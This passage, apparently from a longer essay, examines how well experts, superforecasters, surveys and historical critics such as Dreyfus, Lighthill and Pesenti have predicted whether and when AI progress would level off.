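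Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argues that there are still three reasons to distrust experts' dates. Experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that the task is unsuitable for them. The disagreement shows that most of the dates must be far off, though some experts could still be better than others. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The dates of 15 predictions had passed, but until human-level AI arrived, every prediction that came due was bound to fail, and predictions of later dates remained untested. The case against the experts therefore depends mostly on the research on expertise.

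Armstrong and Sotala also made a distinction that is useful for plateau forecasts. Some progress comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, and some needs "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced dates are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to date. One of their examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem in mathematics, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

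A plateau forecast has to predict whether present methods will run out of money or electricity, which is largely a question about grind, and whether a successor to them will arrive in time, which is largely a question about insight.

### The argument from novelty

The case against trusting experts on a plateau has four premises:

1. People become skilled at a judgement only through feedback on judgements of that kind.
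2. A technology plateaus once or never, so nobody gets this feedback.
3. A new technology has no settled reference class, so nobody can learn from other cases instead.
4. Knowing how to build a thing is not the same as knowing where its improvement ends.

If all four are true, AI experts have no special authority on when AI will level off.

The premise about feedback is well supported for intuition, which is what Kahneman and Klein studied. It is less convincing for calculations based on a well-tested theory. Pollack had never seen clock speeds level off, but he could warn that heat would become an obstacle to faster processors because the physics of heat was well understood. AI has no comparable theory. Scaling laws describe regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance, but Alexander points out in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that nobody knows why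 they work or whether they might stop working. So the feedback premise is a bigger problem for forecasts about AI than for forecasts about chips.

Even if a technology's overall rise levels off only once or never, individual AI methods have stalled before, and researchers have watched it happen. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. About a decade earlier, it had led to breakthroughs in Atari games, and many researchers hoped it would lead to general AI, but the techniques did not work well outside narrow domains like games. Reinforcement learning later became important again in training reasoning models, so even experts who correctly saw that it had stalled could have been wrong to write it off.

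Experience of this kind may help researchers recognise when a method is nearing its limits, but it is less useful for predicting when another will replace it. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander's sequel to the essay on S-curves, lists six landmarks on the way to today's models, from early neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. The second and third are 43 years apart, and the last two are two years apart. A forecaster could use this list to estimate how often new methods arrive, but the estimate would depend on whether the long gap or the short one is more typical. Recent steps are also easier to remember, which may make progress seem to have sped up more than it has.

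Other technologies offer only limited guidance on when AI progress will level off, because their periods of growth have varied so much. Airspeed records rose for about 70 years and then stopped. Intel's clock speeds rose quickly for at least 25 years before they levelled off, and transistor counts are still rising after 60. A forecaster who compares AI to clock speeds will expect an earlier plateau than one who compares it to transistor counts, and there is no rule for choosing the correct comparison. That is a reason to give wide ranges, but not to ignore other technologies altogether. Outsiders have the same difficulty choosing a comparison as experts do.

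The last premise is true, as fractionated expertise would suggest. Some lithography experts, for example, mistook the performance of current components for physical limits. But people who build a technology can still know something about its limits, as Pollack's warning from inside Intel showed.

Together, the premises justify refusing to accept an expert's plateau date on authority alone, but not ignoring the expert's reasons or trusting an amateur instead. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging amateurs' predictions without regard to who made them, for example by asking whether a prediction would be just as convincing if the Archbishop of Canterbury had made it. The same test is useful for experts' predictions of plateau dates.

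### What insiders know and what they sell

Narayanan and colleagues argue that forecasts by people inside AI companies deserve little extra weight, even though these people have private information as well as technical knowledge. Industry leaders had assured the public that larger models would keep bringing large gains for years. In late 2024, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models, and within weeks many insiders were saying that the era of simply building larger models was over. According to the essay, they changed their view on the basis of very little new information.

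Narayanan and colleagues estimate that insiders' private knowledge puts them at most a few months ahead of the public, because many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models. That lead helps a little with a three-year forecast and would hardly help with a twenty-year one. They also argue that universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and that forecasts depend at least as much on business and social factors as on technical ones, and engineers tend to underrate the former.

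Narayanan and colleagues' main example of insiders' poor record is self-driving cars, about which the industry was too optimistic for most of the 2010s. One example can't establish how often insiders are wrong, and they recommend a systematic study of insiders' predictions. AI has continued to improve quickly since their essay appeared, so insiders who expected continued progress have been right so far, although some of the progress came from reasoning models instead of the larger training runs they had emphasised. Narayanan and colleagues did not predict a plateau either. They warned that it was too early to conclude that the old approach had stopped working, since nobody had shown that many new ideas had been tried and failed.

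Insiders also have a financial interest in what they predict. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance of a plateau soon, and a company's leader has seen internal results that reveal whether one is coming. If a plateau is coming, the leader says so publicly 10% of the time and otherwise predicts growth. If not, the leader still predicts a plateau 2% of the time, perhaps out of caution. A prediction of growth should then lower the outsiders' probability only from 20% to 19%, while a prediction of a plateau should raise it to 56%. The growth forecast is weak evidence because the leader would probably make it whether or not a plateau was coming.

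It can be hard to tell which forecast is against someone's interest. Narayanan and colleagues point to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who promoted larger models while OpenAI needed to raise money and talked about their limits after founding a company with much less capital. Each position suited his company at the time. Critics of the industry have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, sell a book called *AI Snake Oil*. A financial interest is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but not evidence that the opposite is true.

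Experts have some knowledge that helps in forecasting a plateau. Data centres, chip factories and power plants take years to build, so people who follow orders and construction can estimate how much computing power will be available a few years ahead. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these details expect growth to continue at the current rate for another few years. This knowledge is most useful for forecasts up to about five years ahead, because nobody has yet ordered chips for 2046. It also covers only the resources that go into AI, and capability also depends on how well developers use them.

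Specialists may also understand mechanisms that outsiders miss. This could explain why Tetlock's specialists did well on nuclear weapons, since weapons programmes develop slowly and leave signs specialists can recognise. The specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. AI progress depends on some things that change slowly, such as the electricity supply, and on others that can change suddenly, such as training methods. Experts probably have a larger advantage in forecasting the slow ones.

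### Who has to prove what

If nobody can say when AI will level off, nobody can be confident that it will still be improving in 2036. Doubts about expert knowledge therefore count equally against confident forecasts of growth and of a plateau. Even so, each side tends to think the other has to prove its case.

Alexander demands that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level of capability either give a model or use a default based on the trend's age. Alexander asks whether their models include data-centre growth and algorithmic improvements, and where they differ from other forecasters' published models. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) makes a similar argument, based partly on AI companies' revenue. It argues that very slow AI progress would require revenue growth to fall dramatically, and that people who expect this need to show why.

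Revenue is an unreliable guide to a plateau, however. Narayanan and colleagues argue that it could take a decade or more to build products that make full use of the AI that existed in 2024. If so, revenue could keep growing for years after capability levels off.

People who expect a plateau often reply that every exponential trend ends eventually, so the burden of proof is on those who say this one will continue. Alexander accepts that such trends must end but points out that we can't infer from this when, so the reply doesn't support forecasting a plateau by any particular date.

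A fairer rule is that a forecast needs more evidence the further it is from the default, in either direction. For a trend that began in 2019, the age rule gives a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. To be 95% sure that it will last that long, a forecaster would need evidence about 27 times as likely to appear if the trend lasts as if it ends. Being 95% sure that it will end within the ten years would require a ratio of about 13 in favour of an end. If the trend began in 2012, the default is 58%, and the required ratios are about 14 for continued growth and 27 for an end.

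Asking for a model is reasonable because others can check its assumptions. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) conclude in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that models are better than experts' unaided judgement. They base this on five famous cases, which are a small and unrepresentative sample. A model can also make a bad forecast look rigorous. For example, the lithography experts of 1977 had a correct formula but calculated the wrong limit.

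### Why years of growth prove so little

Predicting growth while it lasts takes no skill, so many years of correct growth forecasts don't show that someone can predict when growth will end. Suppose AI keeps improving for nine years and levels off in the tenth. One forecaster says every year, without looking at any evidence, that there will be no plateau in the next twelve months. Another has real skill, with an 80% chance of warning when a plateau is about to begin, but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the other years.

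| Forecaster | Correct in nine years of growth | Correct in the plateau year | Total out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no plateau" | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Skilled, on average | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |

The unskilled forecaster has the better score but is wrong in the year of the plateau, the only year that matters. For the nine years before that, this forecaster's record is identical to that of someone with perfect foresight, because both would have said "no plateau" every year. Another nine years of growth would not help to tell them apart.

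Continued growth counts against people who repeatedly give a plateau a high probability. If someone says each year that there is a 50% chance of a plateau in the next twelve months, and these probabilities are right, the chance of five years of growth in a row is 1 in 32. Low probabilities are much harder to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 5% every year and another puts it at zero. Growth would have to continue for 59 years before the evidence favoured the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

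A forecaster can only show skill at predicting plateaus if some plateaus occur. Suppose a skilled forecaster warns of 80% of plateaus but also gives false alarms in 20% of growth years, while a guesser gives warnings at random in 20% of all years. Both have the same false alarm rate, so years of growth can't distinguish them. Each correctly predicted plateau favours skill by 4 to 1, so two in a row favour it by 16 to 1 and three by 64 to 1. AI can't have three lasting plateaus on the same measure, so most of the record would have to come from other technologies.

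Researchers would need to choose those technologies before knowing which would stall. They would record each forecast in advance and compare its score with that of a simple alternative, such as the average rate at which technologies plateau. A project that began now with ten-year forecasts would not have full results until after 2036. Back-tests are quicker, but they work better for formulas than for people, because experts already know past outcomes, such as clock speeds levelling off after 2004.

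AI experts have already had forecasts scored, mostly on how quickly AI would improve. They could get more relevant practice by forecasting when progress from a particular method will level off, such as when larger training runs will stop producing much better models. They would learn the results within a few years and could build a track record across several methods. But a forecaster who became good at this might still be bad at predicting whether a new method would arrive in time to keep AI improving.

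## What surveys and forecasting panels expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for explaining it well, so they probably thought harder about their answers than most survey respondents do.

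Some of these forecasters predicted how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They came close to predicting a plateau in spending, though nobody asked any of the forecasters when AI capability would level off.

### Spending that was supposed to flatten

Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the median superforecaster expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. The forecasts for 2050 implied that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered such questions, and just five or six of the experts specialised in AI.

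In a separate comparison, Hadshar put expected spending growth at 6.4 to 11% a year for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5% for experts. These ranges understate how unsure the forecasters were. Each lower figure is the growth rate from a group's low forecast for 2024 to its low forecast for 2050, and each upper figure uses the high forecasts for both years, so neither allows for spending that starts low and ends high. The superforecasters' range widens to about 1 to 14% a year if growth is measured from their median forecast for 2024 to their low and high forecasts for 2050.

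Actual spending grew many times faster. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rate at 3.5-fold. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track only the costliest run, whose cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. This is roughly a doubling every year, the lowest of these estimates. The costliest run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about what the superforecasters' median implied for 2050.

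The teams had given sensible reasons for expecting slow growth. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and developers were running short of text to train on. One team expected costs to level off after 2030 because cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models.

Another team examined a trend OpenAI described in 2018, in which computing costs doubled every 3.6 months. The team noted that if the trend had continued, the largest training run would have cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay. They were right that the trend could not last, but growth could slow considerably and still be very fast.

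Cotra's 2020 forecast was instead based on what companies could afford. She forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, which was apparently too high, with the cost doubling every 2.5 years after that, or growing 32% a year. Her figure for 2025 seems to have been more accurate than the superforecasters' figure for 2024, but her growth rate is also far below the rate so far.

Capability would have kept rising even if spending had levelled off. The superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, so the computing power behind the largest training run would still have grown by about 29% a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, the forecast implied a severe slowdown, with gains from greater computing power about a sixth as fast as the actual ones.

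The forum post *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* sets aside the tournament's spending forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong. Rejecting the forecast amounts is reasonable, since spending would have to stop growing almost immediately for the median 2050 figure to come true. But the idea that spending growth will slow sharply before 2050 is still untested and may well be correct.

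### What the tournament's other questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Four of these were about AI test results. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
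| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better on these four questions, although they too considered each result unlikely. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists in each subject were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the rule.

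Forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide industrial plants would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median specialist 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. Adjusting the forecasts on the assumption that technology always moves faster than people expect would have made this one less accurate.

The institute also found that the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the distant future. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of various risks by 2100, so a good score over two or three years did not help to identify whose long-range views to trust.

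### Researchers who kept moving the date

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found them remarkably good. The median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

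About 740 researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had been reached before the survey. For example, an AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

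Alexander suggests that respondents may have chosen a number of years that sounded right for a problem of a given difficulty. Someone who always says "six years" will be right if asked in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked the same question in 2022. The data partly support this, since the typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The good result in 2016 may therefore be partly luck, which is why a single successful survey is weak evidence of skill.

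In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

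If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies a probability of about 4% for a result by September 2026. Todd's estimate was similar, at 7% by the end of 2027. Forecasters who are surprised this badly have usually misjudged the pace, though events this unlikely do sometimes happen.

The long-range forecasts with known outcomes will also make forecasters seem more pessimistic than they were. A forecast for 2054, like this one, can be proved wrong in 2026 only if the event happens early. Forecasts that were too optimistic, including any that wrongly ruled out a plateau, cannot be proved wrong until much later.

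### The same question, decades apart

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. It also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

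The 2023 survey produced a similar gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the survey's median forecast for when AI could do all tasks as 2047, and for all occupations as 2116.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. In 2016, AI Impacts asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images in a certain way, and the answer was 2020, but when it asked for the chance of this by 2026, the answer was also 50%.

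Tournament forecasters, who had months to think, were inconsistent too. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the experts gave a 16% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. They gave only a 10% chance that the economy would grow that fast in any year up to 2100, from any cause. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers a longer period and more causes. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% and 3%.

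The headline date also depends on how researchers process the answers. Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve through each set and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three respondents give 2035, 2050 and 2150 as their dates. The same answers have a median of 2050 and a mean of 2078.

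The single year reported from a survey is therefore much less precise than it looks. Answers about a plateau would probably be at least as sensitive to wording, because most people have thought even less about when AI will stop improving than about when it will match human abilities.

### A panel that reality overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more systematic project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

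In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that could each take a doctoral student several days to solve. The public's median forecast was 50%. Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' forecast more than four years early.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. According to a reader of the institute's account, there were only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved problems, and a few lucky solutions could change the score a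 great deal.

The panel's median forecasts for METR's time horizon imply that its growth will slow. The institute asked about the length of tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, which is a stricter measure than the length it completes half the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Panellists forecast the record at the end of the year and the date when it would reach eight hours. The last two columns show how quickly the time horizon would have to double to match the median answers.

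| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours by | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7 to 8 years |

For 2026, all three groups forecast roughly a continuation of the long-run trend, in which the ordinary time horizon doubled every seven months. For the years after that, the experts' answers imply that growth would suddenly become four or five times slower. The experts may not have intended this, because the medians come from separate questions and people who answer "2030" may not work out what growth rate that requires. If they did intend it, they were forecasting a sharp slowdown within a year.

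The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the other two groups' forecasts.

The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution favours the optimistic quarter, but one event can't show that they are better forecasters.

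The remaining questions about 2040 mostly concern the use of AI. For example, the median expert expects drugs discovered with AI to account for 25% of sales of newly approved American drugs. Such figures could keep rising for years after capability levels off, as hospitals and companies make fuller use of existing systems.

The panel's AGI forecasts are slightly more informative about a plateau. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. AGI would not arrive if AI levelled off for good below that standard, so an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance can give such a plateau at most 20%. That 20% must also cover other reasons AGI might not arrive by then, such as war, regulation or slow progress. The forecast does not limit the chance of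 a plateau at a higher level.

Specialist knowledge made little difference to what panellists expected. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

### Who was least wrong

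Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events the leaders predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which forecasts to compare. He had joined the expert panel in August 2025, after publishing an essay that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He is open about his errors, including his forecast of a 32% FrontierMath score by the end of 2026, when AI had already reached 94% by September. Of his five panel forecasts, he counts three as within his stated range and two as far too slow.

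The ranking does not hold on every question. On the time horizon, superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts and expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark two years sooner. Some company leaders were also more than slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In 2026, leading models still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's office-work test.

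A forecasting error that looks small at six months could be large over longer periods. If something expected in six months arrives in 18, it is a year late. If something expected in ten years is delayed by the same proportion, it is 20 years late.

Forecasters have also predicted AI progress well at times. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, to forecast results for the end of 2025. The table gives their median forecasts and the outcomes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

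| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too high on one, too low on two others, and far off on revenue. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model while the survey was open. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-range beliefs were better.

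### Many misses with one cause

The many forecasts that AI exceeded are weaker evidence that forecasters are too cautious than they seem, because the questions are closely related. The same new models raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use, so a forecaster who misjudges the models will be wrong about all three.

Statisticians can estimate how much a set of related results is worth. If n results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are as informative about the average error as

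n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, so 0.7 is only an illustration, but a dozen misses could easily amount to two or three separate lessons.

Todd's explanation of his own misses supports this. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. AI stayed on the faster trend, so several of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. If it had returned to the slower trend, many of the people who now look too cautious would have forecast too much progress.

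Most of the scored forecasts looked less than five years ahead. The main exceptions are long-range forecasts that were settled early and the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which Alexander graded after seven years. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Because AI improved throughout the period, the scores can't show who would have recognised an approaching plateau.

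### Asking about a plateau directly

The institute asked the expert panel what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, so the experts' answers were not probabilities. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance that AI progress would level off near its current level by 2030, and for a few weeks in November 2025 the panel seemed to have forecast a plateau.

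The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. An expert who was certain that 28% of panellists would choose "slow" and 49% "moderate" would answer 28% for "slow", even though they thought it had no chance of coming first. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report. One critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress and so did not describe a plateau.

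The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

This result concerns only whether present methods will fall short of AGI, though many people would read it as a prediction that AI will level off. A researcher could agree with the majority and still expect new methods to keep AI improving without a pause. The question also set no date and didn't specify how much a method can change before it no longer counts as current. If reasoning models or their successors eventually reach AGI, the 76% could defend their answer by calling these new approaches, and their critics could reply that they were the old ones scaled up.

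In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published scenarios for AI up to 2030, one of which is a stall. Scenarios can help governments prepare for several outcomes, but without probabilities they are not forecasts, so the stall scenario can't be judged right or wrong even if AI keeps improving until 2030. To turn it into a forecast that can be scored, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel for the probability that METR's time horizon will grow by less than 10% a year for three years in a row.

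## Predictions since 1965 that AI would stall

Surveys have seldom asked experts directly about a plateau, but individual critics have been predicting since the 1960s that AI would stall. Some meant that AI systems would stop improving, and others that researchers would lose their funding. A collapse in funding, known as an AI winter, differs from a plateau because systems can keep improving on little money and can stall even when money is plentiful.

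### A boundary for digital computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first to argue that AI had begun to stagnate. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. A well-known chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had learned mainly how hard it was.

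Dreyfus thought AI would stall because programs worked by following explicit rules and checking possibilities one at a time. A human chess player notices an undefended rook before considering any moves. Dreyfus argued that no digital computer could do this, separate the essential from the inessential, or tolerate ambiguity as people do. He therefore expected progress on simple formal problems such as draughts, little progress on chess, and none on everyday activities such as using language. He concluded that "the boundary is near" but gave no date. He thought researchers would need an entirely different sort of computer to get past it.

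Dreyfus was right to doubt the optimists of the time. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But digital computers now translate and hold conversations, which Dreyfus had considered impossible for them. They do this with networks that learn from examples rather than with hand-written rules, so his criticism of the methods of 1965 has held up much better than his forecast.

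### Lighthill's forecast and the money

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he approved of work on specialised automation and on computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of research meant to connect the two by building robots and programs with general abilities.

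Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to consider every grouping of the facts it knows. With n facts there are 2ⁿ groupings, about a million for 20 facts and a billion for 30. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts, so better hardware would hardly help. Programs avoided the problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

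In his 1973 survey of AI, James Lighthill forecast that over the next 25 years general-purpose research would keep failing, lose prestige and eventually lose funding, while specialised work would make substantial progress. He also reported a common view among people who had studied the field that general systems able to learn and use a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. His pessimism on this point was correct nearly 30 years ahead, a considerable achievement given that some respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

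However, Lighthill did not forecast a plateau, and some of his narrower judgements were too gloomy. Machine recognition of handwriting appeared completely out of reach to him, but by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also found that the best chess programs played like members of an English county club, which meant they had improved considerably in the seven years since Dreyfus described them as stagnant.

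Lighthill's funding forecast came true in Britain almost at once, partly because he was advising the council whose behaviour he was predicting. The report was meant to help the council decide which AI projects to support, as the AI researcher John McCarthy points out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. An introduction to the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council itself, which lasted almost a decade.

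The council may have been inclined to cut back anyway. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar reports archival evidence that it had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and mentions the council's concerns about cost. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill credited his report with bringing about a reorganisation that had greatly helped AI research at Edinburgh. In 1986 he gave an interview under the headline "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

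Lighthill's report probably hastened and deepened the downturn in British AI research, so the downturn is poor evidence of his skill as a forecaster. His forecast about capability is a fairer test, because a British research council could not have stopped American laboratories from building a general-purpose system.

### The AI winter described in advance

AI funding had recovered by 1984, when researchers at the annual AAAI conference discussed whether it would disappear again. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a worst case for five years later, in which the American military's main computing programme had collapsed, Japan had abandoned its rival "fifth generation" project, every start-up had failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were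 calling this the "AI Winter".

McDermott added that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, though people sometimes remember it as a prediction. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more pessimistic and said that doomsday was coming. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. Schank expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior defence officials.

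Ron Ohlander, who represented the military research agency DARPA, expected some AI companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would instead learn what it could do.

The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards. Japan's project lasted until 1992 but did not reach its main goals. Schank came closest. Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his own agency. None of them gave a probability, so we cannot tell how much better Schank's judgement was.

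These predictions were about funding and expectations, and AI capability kept rising after the funding collapsed. Chess programs continued to improve, and in 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, an early success for the approach behind today's AI.

### Walls in the deep-learning years

In July 2019 Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, discussed an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), he expected more computing power to keep bringing gains, but at a slower rate, because nobody could sustain tenfold growth. Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says* quotes him as saying that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment.

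By December Pesenti had become more pessimistic. In *Is AI Development About To Hit Wall*, a Wired interview by Knight (2019), he said that a leading experiment might cost seven figures but would never cost nine or ten, because nobody could afford it. "It means we're going to hit the wall," he said, and added that in many ways AI already had.

Pesenti's July forecast that spending would grow more slowly was right. An experiment that cost $1 million in 2019 would cost $10 trillion by 2026 if the price rose tenfold every year, and actual costs have grown far more slowly. But he mistook slower growth for a hard limit, and his December forecast that costs would not reach nine figures was wrong, since the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, by December 2022 he was excited by the progress of language models, though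 still sceptical of the term "AGI".

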